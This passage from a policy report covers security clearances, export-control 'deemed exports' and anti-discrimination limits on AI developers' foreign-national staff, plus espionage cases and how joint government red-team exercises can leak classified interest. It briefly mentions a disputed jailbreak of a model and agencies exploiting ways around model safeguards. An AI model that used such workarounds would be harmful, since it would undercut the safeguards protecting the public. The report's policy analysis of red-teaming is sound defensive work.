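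Less is known about clearances at other companies. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials have said xAI's model is cleared for classified systems, but this does not show which employees hold clearances. Future work may not add many cleared employees. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance.

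Existing cleared staff could still save a developer time. The company would already have its facility clearance, and an engineer who moved from customer support to threat intelligence would not need a second investigation at the same level. An agency would only have to establish her new need-to-know.

### The case for clearing a few, and what they could do

The argument has four premises:

1. Some information loses its value when an agency rewrites it at a lower classification.
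2. A few people at a developer can decide what to do about it.
3. Those people can get the work done without disclosing the secret.
4. Their clearances will arrive soon enough, and last long enough, to be worth the trouble.

Engineers probably do need the original reports in some cases. In the hypothetical weight theft case, leaving the debugging tool out of the rewritten report could turn an hour's search into days of work. Rewriting transcripts of a failed weapons test loses even more, because the engineer needs to see the dangerous answer itself.

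Whether clearing a few people is enough depends on the work. A security chief can order a log search or suspend a transfer on her own authority. But retraining a model takes many people to write examples, review code and run tests, and most of them would be uncleared.

It is hard for a cleared engineer to act on a secret without disclosing it to uncleared colleagues. Suppose she learns that her company's model gives useful help with one step of building a chemical weapon. She asks a colleague to add training examples about one group of reactions. He asks why those reactions matter, and she is not allowed to tell him. Her request may reveal the answer, particularly if she makes it the morning after visiting a government building. If she asks for examples covering all of chemistry, she protects the secret but loses much of the benefit of knowing it. Uncleared reviewers also cannot tell whether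 her fix addresses the real problem, so they could miss her mistakes.

She and the agency can reduce this difficulty by agreeing in advance what she may ask for. In the theft case, the agency might approve a request to search ten internal tools, including the debugging tool, and to start with three of them. She can also help the agency write a better unclassified version, because she knows which details her colleagues need. This may be the most valuable thing a cleared engineer does, because an agency official would have to guess which details those are, and an uncleared engineer cannot see what the agency has left out.

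A cleared executive can make some decisions without explaining them, such as delaying a release, moving staff to a neglected problem or stopping work on a defence that she knows will fail. Her colleagues may resent an unexplained order, but they can carry it out. The case for clearance is therefore stronger for managers and security staff than for engineers who train models.

A cleared engineer takes on obligations that outlast the job. The standard nondisclosure agreement binds her for life unless the government releases her. People who see intelligence from the most protected sources sign a further agreement to submit relevant writing for review before publication. This is a burden for a researcher who builds her reputation on papers and open-source code. She may also forget whether an idea came from a public paper or a classified report, and avoid the whole subject to be safe. If she joins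 another developer, she will still know the classified information but cannot use it there until an agency gives her access again.

### When a developer falls out with its sponsor

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows how much this route depends on good relations with the government. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company received a letter on 4 March confirming its designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, claiming in its complaint that the government was already cancelling contracts (Fortune, 2026). Without a contract or other agreement, a company no longer has the need on which its clearance depends. The government can then end the clearance, and the company has to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

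In practice, Anthropic kept some access. The company stated in its filing that its employees' clearances "remain in place today", and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that NSA was using Mythos. But a cleared engineer's access to classified information would depend on which agencies still wanted to work with her employer.

After a short interruption, a developer can usually restore an engineer's access without a new investigation if she still works there and remains eligible. An interruption is more dangerous during an attack, when the developer might go several weeks without the reports it needs.

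NSPM-11 allows waivers, but agencies do not have to grant them. An agency head who grants one must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. Some may hesitate to put their names to an exception for a company the president has attacked. Waivers also last at most one year, which is short compared with the time a clearance takes. If a company submitted a new engineer for Top Secret clearance on the first day of a waiver and her case took the average 243 days, she would have 122 days of access before the waiver expired.

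The memorandum's rule on ending contracts also covers subcontractors, so a developer could not avoid it by working through a cloud company. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, said the administration clearly wanted to "get rid of a contractor easier". She added that the effect would depend on how officials wrote individual contracts.

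A second sponsor would give a developer some protection. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearance decisions, so an agreement with the Department of Energy could preserve a company's need for access after a dispute with the Pentagon. That agreement would not help if the president told every agency to stop dealing with the company. Homeland Security's programme might be more durable, since it does not depend on a contract, but officials there could still decline to share.

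### Proposals for change

LawAI proposed a national reserve of already-cleared experts who would train together and have job protections like those of military reservists. It also recommended an expedited clearance process for crises, with more investigators, wider use of temporary access and a shorter look-back period for past drug use. LawAI designed these changes to shorten the wait for experts entering government service, but they would also help developers if agencies applied them to engineers who stayed at their companies. It acknowledged that companies might refuse to lend their specialists during a crisis, when the companies themselves would need them most.

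NSPM-11 adopted the idea of a reserve without settling these details. If officials wait for a crisis to choose the reserve's members, the crisis could be over before they are cleared. Clearing them beforehand would avoid the delay, but the government would have to keep clearing replacements for people it might never call on.

In Congress, an intelligence authorisation bill called for an "AI Security Playbook" to protect advanced systems from theft, covering subjects that include clearance decisions and insider threats. ClearanceJobs welcomed the proposal and predicted that cleared engineers would become the gatekeepers of AI used for national security. The site has an interest in that outcome because it earns its money from recruiting cleared workers. A commercial developer that tried to staff its core teams with cleared engineers would have to exclude many of its foreign engineers.

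The help with personnel vetting in section 4(c) could be less disruptive. The government might warn a developer about a job applicant, or teach the developer's security staff what to look for, without giving anyone a clearance. This would reduce the risk of theft from inside the company, but would not let the people vetted read classified reports.

### How many engineers to sponsor

Suppose Developer X wants two people with Top Secret clearance in each of four functions: network security, account abuse, safeguards and model evaluation. Assume 20 per cent of staff leave each year and 10 per cent of applicants are refused or withdraw. Both rates are invented, but the processing time is the current average of 243 days, or 0.67 of a year.

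The chance that an applicant is still at X after 243 days is 0.8^0.67, or about 86 per cent. The chance that she is also approved is 0.86 × 0.9, or about 78 per cent. X therefore needs to sponsor 8 ÷ 0.78, or a little over ten people, to expect eight cleared engineers. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Processing time | Yearly turnover | Refused or withdrawn | Average number to sponsor for eight clearances |
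| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 243 days (Top Secret) | 20% | 10% | 10.3 |
| 197 days (Secret) | 20% | 10% | 10.0 |
| 243 days | 20% | 25% | 12.4 |
| 243 days | 40% | 10% | 12.5 |

The task is harder than the averages suggest, because X needs two cleared people in each of four functions, and extra network defenders cannot replace missing safeguards engineers. If X sponsors three people per function, 12 in all, it has only about a 58 per cent chance of getting at least two cleared in every function. If it sponsors four per function, the chance rises to about 86 per cent, but sponsoring 16 people to fill eight posts could look like the cache of cleared employees that the rules forbid.

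If X clears only one engineer per function, the chance that at least one function loses its cleared engineer within 243 days, the time needed to replace her, is about 45 per cent. With two per function, the chance that at least one function loses both in that time is about 7 per cent.

Once all eight posts are filled, X can expect to lose 1.6 cleared engineers a year and will have to sponsor about two replacements. If it waits for each engineer to leave before submitting a replacement for clearance, about one post in eight will be empty at any time. X can shorten the gap by submitting a new hire as soon as she has accepted a written offer, provided she will start within 45 days of getting her clearance.

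The calculation also assumes that X has enough citizens to nominate. If three of the six engineers on its safeguards team are foreign nationals, X can sponsor at most the other three. Even if two of those get clearances, they will have to work on the model's safeguards with four colleagues who are not allowed to know what they have read.

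## What foreign-national staff may be told and may work on

Developer X cannot get clearances for the foreign nationals on its safeguards team, but their lack of clearance does not by itself determine what it may tell them or which jobs it may give them. Two bodies of law apply, and companies often confuse them. Secrecy law controls access to classified information and depends on citizenship. Export law controls access to certain unclassified technology and depends on whether someone is a "foreign person", a term narrower than "foreign national" because it excludes permanent residents and some protected people, such as refugees. An engineer who is a permanent resident can therefore be barred from reading a Secret report but allowed to work with export-controlled technology.

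### Secrecy law and the exception for non-citizens

President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) sets the general rule that only US citizens who have passed an investigation are eligible for classified information. The rule covers contractors' staff as well as officials. The order also prohibits discrimination by national origin, so an engineer who became a citizen last year can apply on the same terms as one born in the US, but a permanent resident of 20 years cannot.

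As an exception, section 2.6 of the order lets an agency give a non-citizen limited access for a specific project or contract if she has special expertise and there are compelling reasons connected with the agency's mission. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of her life, and the agency may not show her anything above the level the United States could release to her country. Only the agency head or a designated senior official can waive these conditions.

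For company staff, the exception takes the form of a Limited Access Authorization. The Code of Federal Regulations reserves it for rare cases in which a government contract urgently needs someone's unique or unusual skills and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. X could probably show that its best safeguards engineer has unusual skills. It would find it harder to explain why none of its American engineers could do the work. Even with an authorization, she could see nothing above Secret, and several categories would stay closed to her at any level:

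- Restricted Data, and the related category of Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons;
- intelligence information;
- information that no disclosure official has approved for release to her country;
- communications security information, such as the details of government codes;
- secrets that another government supplied in confidence.

These exclusions remove most of what developers need. Secret reports about attackers are usually intelligence, and NNSA's detailed findings on nuclear weapons are likely to contain Restricted Data. NSA might well treat the results of its cyber tests as intelligence too. The authorization could still help with, for example, a government laboratory's Secret finding about chemical weapons, if officials had approved its release to the engineer's country.

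The procedure is also slow. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the company must first get either a written decision that the information can be disclosed to the engineer's country or an export licence from the State Department. The official responsible for the contract then endorses the application, and the company submits it with proof of her citizenship and a plan for controlling what she sees. Once DCSA approves, she completes the SF 86 questionnaire. Investigators examine her as thoroughly as they would a candidate for Top Secret, although she can see nothing above Secret. She cannot get the temporary access that a citizen might get while waiting. Her access ends with the project, and DCSA treats anything she sees outside the project's scope as a compromise of classified information.

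### Why a "releasable to" marking is not enough

Some classified documents carry a marking such as "REL TO USA, CAN", which means that the United States may release the contents to the Canadian government. Canada receives these documents through official channels, agrees to protect them and passes them to people it has cleared. The marking does not allow a manager at X to show the document to a Canadian engineer, who works for an American company and does not represent Canada.

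A Canadian employee would need an authorization, a nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. Under Executive Order 12968, she may see only information that can be released to Canada, and the agency must decide separately whether to give her access to it. The authorization cannot cover intelligence reports, however they are marked. A Canadian security clearance would support her application but not replace it.

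Agencies may also mark controlled unclassified information as closed to foreign nationals. A broader rule, 32 CFR 117.19 (as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), allows a company with a facility clearance to disclose non-public government information to foreign persons only as its contract specifies. If the contract doesn't cover this, X should assume that it cannot pass an unclassified warning to the Canadian.

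X can avoid this problem by settling the question before any warning arrives. Its agreement with the agency could let X share unclassified threat reports with any employee who needs them and limit particular items to a narrower group. Permanent residents could receive items marked "US persons only" but not those marked "US citizens only." An agency official may choose the stricter phrase out of habit and exclude half the team that has to act on the warning.

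### Export law and deemed exports

Three sets of regulations matter here. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with military uses, along with some less sensitive military items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them. The Energy Department's rules, in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover unclassified nuclear technology. All three generally exclude information that is already public.

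Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, just as sending a controlled file abroad does. This is called a deemed export, and showing the person a screen or explaining a method aloud can be enough. Under the Commerce Department's EAR, the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department's ITAR is stricter and counts every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. If a Canadian engineer was once a citizen of Iran, the Commerce Department would treat her as Canadian, but the State Department would also consider Iran.

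AI complicates these rules because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. If an engineer who is a foreign person tests whether an unreleased model can help with a weapon and receives such an answer, the test becomes a deemed export. A developer may be unable to restrict access in advance, as a jet-engine maker can with controlled drawings, because it may learn that an answer was controlled only after someone has read it.

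Part 810 is particularly relevant to testing a model's nuclear knowledge, because it implements a part of the Atomic Energy Act that restricts American help with producing plutonium and enriched uranium abroad. The Energy Department gives general permission to export many kinds of nuclear technology to listed countries. Exports to other countries need a specific authorization, as do exports of enrichment technology to any country. Suppose X wants a Canadian engineer to test whether its model can solve non-public problems in running an enrichment plant. Canada is on the general list, but X might still need a specific authorization because of the subject. An export authorization would not let the engineer see Restricted Data, which remains under the secrecy rules.

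Under section 126.18 of the ITAR, nationality alone does not bar access. A foreign company approved to receive unclassified technical data may share it with employees from other countries without a separate licence for each. Either the employee must have a security clearance from the host government, or the company must screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, and business ties or continuing contact with their nationals.

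Just Security offers this as a model for American AI companies. The companies could copy the method, but the exemption applies to recipients abroad, so they could not use it for staff in the United States. X would still need a licence to release ITAR technical data to a Canadian at its San Francisco office.

### Four employees under both laws

The combined effect is easiest to see with four employees at X, three of them in San Francisco and one in London.

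| Employee | Classified information | Controlled unclassified technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-British dual citizen | Can apply for a full clearance | No export licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | A limited authorization in theory, almost nothing in practice | No export licence needed |
| Canadian on a work visa | A limited authorization, up to Secret | Often no licence under the EAR; generally a licence under the ITAR |
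| Indian citizen in London | No limited authorization while posted abroad | Export rules for Britain apply, and her Indian citizenship can matter too |

The dual citizen counts as an American under both laws. Adjudicators would consider her British ties under SEAD 4's guidelines, but they would not reject her merely for having a second passport. If she is cleared and has a need-to-know, she can read the classified annex to a test report. She can also run a test that might produce controlled technology.

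Classification rules and export law differ more in how they treat the Chinese engineer. Any limited authorization could cover only information that the United States had approved for release to China, which is unlikely to include anything X needs. Investigators might also be unable to check the years she spent there. Yet because she is a permanent resident, export law does not treat her as a foreign person. X can let her run a test whose answers may contain controlled military technology, as long as the answers are not classified. If she had only a work visa, X would need licences for much of the same work, and the State Department's policy is to deny them for Chinese nationals.

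For the Canadian, the type of information matters more. With a limited authorization, she could read a Secret chemical finding that the United States had approved for release to Canada, but not a Secret intelligence report about thieves targeting her own team. Much of the technology under the EAR can go to Canada without a licence, but X would still have to check the ITAR and Part 810 before giving her weapons-related tests. The limited authorization does not replace those checks, because DCSA states that it cannot serve as an export authorization.

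The London engineer is in the weakest position under American secrecy law. DCSA prohibits companies from assigning foreign-national employees abroad to programmes that involve access to classified information. If X sends her controlled technology, it is exporting to Britain. Section 126.18 might help her, though not the Canadian, if the London office is approved to receive the data and screens its staff. Her Indian citizenship would not raise a presumption against her, but regular dealings with officials in a country of concern could. Britain has its own nationality rules for the secrets it holds.

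If the agency releases an unclassified warning without restrictions, X can give it to all four.

### The letter of June 2026

In June 2026 the government used export law to control access to two models, regardless of what information they produced. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign persons anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign-person employees from using them.

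*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes the letter differently, saying Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national", including "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic's Chinese engineers with permanent residence would lose access if the letter used "foreign national" in its ordinary sense, but would keep it if the letter used the export-law term. A company that receives such a letter has to find out which meaning the department intends before it can tell its staff who may resume work on the model.

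The letter arrived three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. RUSI reports that the government's reasons included a disagreement over a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). That reason made the restriction awkward, because some of the engineers Anthropic might have asked to investigate the jailbreak could no longer open the model. There appears to be no public account of whether the restriction delayed a fix.

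Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. The decision applied only to those two models, so another letter could impose similar limits on a future model. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that, before the June executive order, officials had considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the proposal out of the order.

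Developers can prepare for another letter more easily than they can prevent one. If X already knows which employees are foreign persons and which teams depend on them, it can restrict the right accounts within hours and keep its American and permanent-resident staff working. It should also give two people who are not foreign persons the access needed to repair each critical safeguard. Neither step would have kept Anthropic's customers connected, because Anthropic could not determine the nationality of everyone who used its models.

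### How many researchers the rules affect

No developer publishes the citizenship of its technical staff. The usual substitutes are surveys of researchers, which count different groups. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. This group includes naturalized citizens and Americans by birth who took a degree abroad. The share who could not get a clearance must therefore be smaller, but the estimate does not show by how much.

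The article also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks where AI researchers study and work. It reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. An earlier edition of the tracker, based on the 2022 conference, gave the same 38 per cent for a different group, top researchers at American institutions, so the new figure needs some caution. A first degree in China also does not establish citizenship. Still, the figures suggest that an employer who avoided Chinese-educated staff would lose access to a large part of the field.

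Even a moderate share of foreign nationals makes all-citizen teams rare. In an invented example, 40 per cent of X's engineers are foreign nationals and a quarter of those have permanent residence, so 30 per cent of the engineers are foreign persons. If X formed teams of six at random, the chance that a team contained no foreign nationals would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent, and the chance that it contained no foreign persons would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Under either law, X would have to divide the work within most of its teams or reorganise them.

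### Technology control plans and graduated vetting

Other industries divide such work with a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists the elements that the Commerce Department looks for:

- commitment from management;
- physical security;
- information security;
- personnel screening;
- training;
- self-evaluation.

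Keeping controlled files in a separate folder and recording who opens it, as a defence contractor might do with drawings, works less well for a model that can generate controlled information on request. Just Security therefore proposes that developers record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These records would discourage misuse and help a company find out what it had released. They would also collect the most dangerous answers in one place, so the company would have to protect the log at least as carefully as the model and restrict who could search it.

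The article proposes that companies vet people according to the harm they could do with their access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government restriction lists. For those who query unreleased models, or run tests on weapons and hacking, they would review contacts with countries of concern. The few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks modelled on those for security clearances.

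This would make the burden of vetting roughly proportional to the danger. A Canadian who works on billing would hardly notice it, but an engineer who could steal the weights would have to answer intrusive questions, as cleared staff already do. However, a review of contacts can disadvantage some nationalities. If "continuing contact with nationals" of China counts against someone, a Chinese engineer who telephones her parents every Sunday will fail or have to explain the calls, while a German with no friends in China will pass. X would reduce this problem by asking whether a contact works for a government, wants information or can put pressure on the engineer, and by asking American staff in the same jobs the same questions.

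Vetting also cannot replace a licence that the law requires. Each application to the Commerce Department covers one foreign person, and X must keep that person away from the controlled work until the department answers. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but Just Security found none comparable for Chinese nationals. It concludes that developers may have to exclude Chinese nationals who are foreign persons from tests designed to elicit weapons information, while letting them work on the model generally. This exclusion is much narrower than the one Commerce imposed in June, but it would still make safeguards harder to repair, because excluded engineers would have to work from a colleague's description of the answers that got through.

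### California's reporting law and government help

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law makes confidential vetting difficult. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys a background investigation from an outside firm must tell the employee what it will cover, obtain written permission, and provide a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. An applicant investigated for working for an intelligence service could obtain the evidence the company found.

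Just Security suggests that NSPM-11's offer to help vet personnel could be a way around this. The government would keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation about access. The article also proposes that Congress override the relevant state procedures for a limited set of sensitive jobs.

Both proposals would protect intelligence sources but harm some employees who have done nothing wrong. An agency might confuse an engineer with someone who has the same name, and she would lose her project without learning why. Someone refused a clearance has better protection. Under Executive Order 12968, she receives as full a written explanation as national security allows, can ask for the documents behind the decision, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people. An agency that advises X on personnel should offer similar protections, even if the reviewer has to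 examine secret evidence without showing it to the employee. X should also treat the agency's recommendation as advice about a particular kind of access, because a concern that someone might copy model weights is not a reason to dismiss her if she could do other work.

### Limits on sorting staff by nationality

Anti-discrimination law limits how far a developer can restrict foreign-national staff beyond what secrecy and export law require. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting or dismissing protected workers because of their citizenship status. Protected workers include citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government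 contract requires a particular status.

X may require citizenship for a job that needs a full clearance, but it would take a legal risk if it hired only citizens for the whole safeguards team because one member reads classified reports. Export law gives even less support for a citizens-only rule, since permanent residents and refugees can receive controlled technology without a licence. A voluntary partnership with an agency probably does not change this unless the agreement itself requires citizens for particular work.

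Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers a wider range of decisions, including assignments and promotions, and it protects people on work visas. It prohibits discrimination by national origin but allows some distinctions based on citizenship. A company that kept all engineers of Chinese descent off a project would almost certainly violate it, since many of them may be Americans. Title VII has its own exception for jobs subject to national-security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a manager's general unease about China does not meet it.

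The Justice Department has accused employers of treating export rules as broader than they are. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claims that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs because of a mistaken view of export law. It dropped that case in 2025, before any judgment on the allegations.

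X can reduce its legal risk by starting with the information and then deciding who may work on it. For each restricted task, it would record which law applies and what status that law requires. It would ask about export status separately from the routine check that every new employee may work in the United States. These steps should keep a permanent resident from losing an assignment because someone confused one status requirement with another.

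### Espionage and the cost of exclusion

The case for stricter treatment of foreign staff rests on a real danger. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The employee, Linwei Ding, is a Chinese national, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Foreign governments can appeal to their citizens' loyalty, threaten their relatives at home, or shelter them from extradition if they steal.

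An unresolved case at OpenAI has added to the concern. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that staff found the recorder behind a television on 30 September, and that the complaint alleges he had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Prosecutors later said that they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations on his computer and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that he denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

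The charge carries up to five years in prison, and no court has convicted him. Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who encouraged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince* reports that their October filing did not allege that this person told him to install the recorder or steal anything. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that prosecutors were due to ask on 3 December for his return to custody.

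The accused engineer had been a permanent resident since September 2020, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Even if the allegations are true, export controls that screened only foreign persons would not have stopped him. Secrecy law would have kept him from getting a full clearance, but he did not need one to enter an ordinary office. Better control of the conference room and regular searches for hidden devices would have been more useful.

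CBS News reports that OpenAI executives met government officials in the same room around the time someone installed the recorder. An official who gives an unclassified warning in a bugged room could reveal it to the people it is about, even if everyone present is an American. Agencies should therefore agree on a secure place for sensitive unclassified briefings, and developers should include the briefing room in their access controls.

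American citizens also spy for foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* announced that a jury had convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of working for Saudi Arabia. RTV SLO's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo* notes that he is an American citizen. His co-defendant, a Saudi engineer accused of looking up more than 6,000 accounts, left the country before he could be arrested. The citizen and the foreign national were accused of similar conduct, although citizenship may have affected their chances of escaping trial.

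A clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) lists Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency among insiders who misused authorised access. Both were American citizens who had passed government vetting, and both spied for years. These cases do not show that citizens and foreign nationals pose the same average risk. That comparison would require the rate of spying in each group, and nobody has published the number of spies in either group at AI companies.

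Exclusion can still be compared with tighter access by using invented numbers. Suppose X has 5,000 employees, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals. Suppose also that one foreign national in 1,000 and one citizen in 3,000 secretly works for another government, which makes the foreign nationals three times as risky. X then has three spies on average, two of them foreign nationals. Excluding every foreign national would remove those two along with 1,998 innocent employees, and leave one spy. If X instead let only 50 randomly chosen employees of any nationality copy model weights, the expected number of spies among them would be 3 × 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.03.

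Spies would try to get onto the list of 50, so X would have to vet those people closely. Even if spies were ten times as likely as other employees to reach the list, the expected number of spies on it would rise only to about 0.3, still below the one who would remain after exclusion. Restricting access also protects against the use of stolen employee accounts. The Indian Express reports that researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the company's main code repository. The account owners' citizenship would have made no difference. OpenAI says it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.

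Excluding foreign nationals would do harm beyond the lost jobs. Just Security warns that researchers who expect American employers to restrict them may take their skills abroad, and that China is actively recruiting. Some would go to competitors of the companies trying to protect their models. X would also lose people who build its safeguards, and the remaining staff would have to do that work more slowly or leave some of it undone.

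There is a reasonable case for treating nationality as one factor in the most sensitive jobs, particularly where a government has a record of threatening relatives or recruiting citizens abroad. The case for a company-wide rule is weaker. A naturalised American may have the same family ties abroad as a colleague on a work visa, and a foreign intelligence service that can no longer recruit the colleague may approach the American instead.

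## Protecting secrets during a joint red-team exercise

In a joint red-team exercise, government experts and a developer's engineers test a model together. NSPM-11 lists such exercises as a possible part of a security partnership but sets no rules for running them. They can save a lot of time, because the experts know which answers would help a weapons programme and the engineers know how to change the model, so a repair can begin the same afternoon. But the engineers also learn from what the experts choose to ask and when they stop asking. NNSA largely avoided this problem with Claude by running its tests in a Top Secret environment and giving Anthropic only high-level findings.

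### How information leaks

Suppose three chemists from a government laboratory spend a day testing Developer X's new model with three of X's engineers, who have no clearances. The chemists want to know whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and they have promised to say nothing classified. They ask the model 200 questions, each of which could have come from a university course.

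The chemists' choice of questions still reveals information. If a weapons project has ten steps and 120 of the questions are about one of them, the engineers can guess that the laboratory considers that step the hardest, or that it has seen a foreign programme working on it. To hide the emphasis completely, the chemists would have to ask 120 questions about every step, or 1,200 in all. They could instead have the engineers write a broad list of questions, then mark the model's answers themselves in private. But then they could not follow up a worrying answer, which is much of the reason for involving experts.

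X's servers may record every question and answer in order, and copies may reach backups, monitoring systems and the store X selects training data from. An engineer will forget most of the questions within a week, but a thief who copies the log two years later gets all of them, including the follow-up questions that show which answers interested the chemists.

The log may also be classified as a compilation even if none of its lines is classified. For this to happen, the lines together must reveal something that meets the standard for classification and that no single line reveals. The laboratory's interest in one step could qualify, although nobody could say which question had made the log classified. X could then have a spillage, meaning classified information on its commercial servers, even though every chemist kept the promise.

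The repair can reveal the finding too. If X trains the model to refuse one narrow group of requests, anyone who has answers from the old version can compare them with the new ones and see what changed. Attackers already compare repaired software with the old version to locate the flaw. X can make the comparison less informative by including the repair in a scheduled update with many other changes, or by training the model to refuse a wider range of requests. Waiting for the update leaves the weakness open, and the wider refusals obstruct legitimate chemists. Waiting makes more sense for a weakness that few people would find by themselves than for one that users may already have noticed.

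### The company's secrets

If the exercise takes place on government premises, X has to supply a copy of its weights. Questioning a model does not alter its weights, but the laboratory is unlikely to return a machine that has held classified questions. The two sides should agree on who may access the copy, when the laboratory will destroy it, and whether the laboratory may train it further. If the laboratory trained the copy on classified transcripts, it would probably have to treat the new weights as classified and could not give them to X.

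The chemists will also see trade secrets, such as how X's safeguards work and what an unreleased model can do. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from release. Even with these protections, an official who later evaluates a rival's bid or goes to work for the rival will still know what she saw. Laboratory staff who work for a contractor should sign X's confidentiality agreement as well.

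An intelligence agency may itself want to exploit a way around the model's safeguards, for instance if foreign targets use the same model. The US government has a process for deciding whether to tell companies about software flaws it discovers, but it is unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in an AI model's behaviour. X should ask for a written promise that the agency will report every weakness it finds during the exercise.

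User data is easier to protect because the exercise does not need any. The Stored Communications Act may bar X from volunteering customers' conversations to the government, but invented prompts can replace them, as they did in the work on the nuclear classifier. X should also give the chemists test accounts that cannot open customer records, since an engineer trying to be helpful might otherwise display a real conversation as an example.

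### When the government can classify a finding

The ownership condition in Executive Order 13526 also covers information that the government controls but does not own. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so an agency does not gain control of private research just by learning about it or considering it dangerous. In a joint exercise, both sides contribute to almost everything, so whether a particular finding meets the condition depends on what each side did.

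| Origin of the finding | Whether the government can classify it |
| --- | --- |
| X's engineers test their own model without government information | No, unless it is nuclear-weapons information |
| X runs a test for the government under a contract | Yes, if it meets the order's other conditions |
| A government chemist questions the model | The question, yes; the answer, probably, because the government helped to produce it |
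| An X engineer works from a classified briefing | Yes, for whatever reveals the content of the briefing |
| Both sides develop a finding and have no agreement about ownership | Open to dispute |

Under the industrial security manual that preceded 32 CFR Part 117, the government could classify work a contractor did outside a classified contract only if the work incorporated classified information the contractor had received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it. X should therefore read the ownership clause in its exercise agreement carefully. A clause that makes all results government property gives the agency a legal basis for classifying what X's own engineers discover.

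An engineer who carries a briefing's classification over into her own notes is doing derivative classification, and she must be trained before she applies the markings. As an authorised holder of the information, she may challenge a marking under the order if she disagrees with it. Her uncleared colleagues have no such right, even though they may know that the same fact appeared in a conference paper last year.

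The government can also restrict private work under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, but only if there is a patent application. If a defence or other designated agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. Orders last up to a year and are renewable, and inventors can seek compensation. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received an order covering a cipher device, but after protests the government withdrew it within months. The Act does not cover a finding that a developer keeps as a trade secret or publishes as a paper without applying for a patent.

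### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information whether or not the government owns it. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or removed from the category. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home has Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down.

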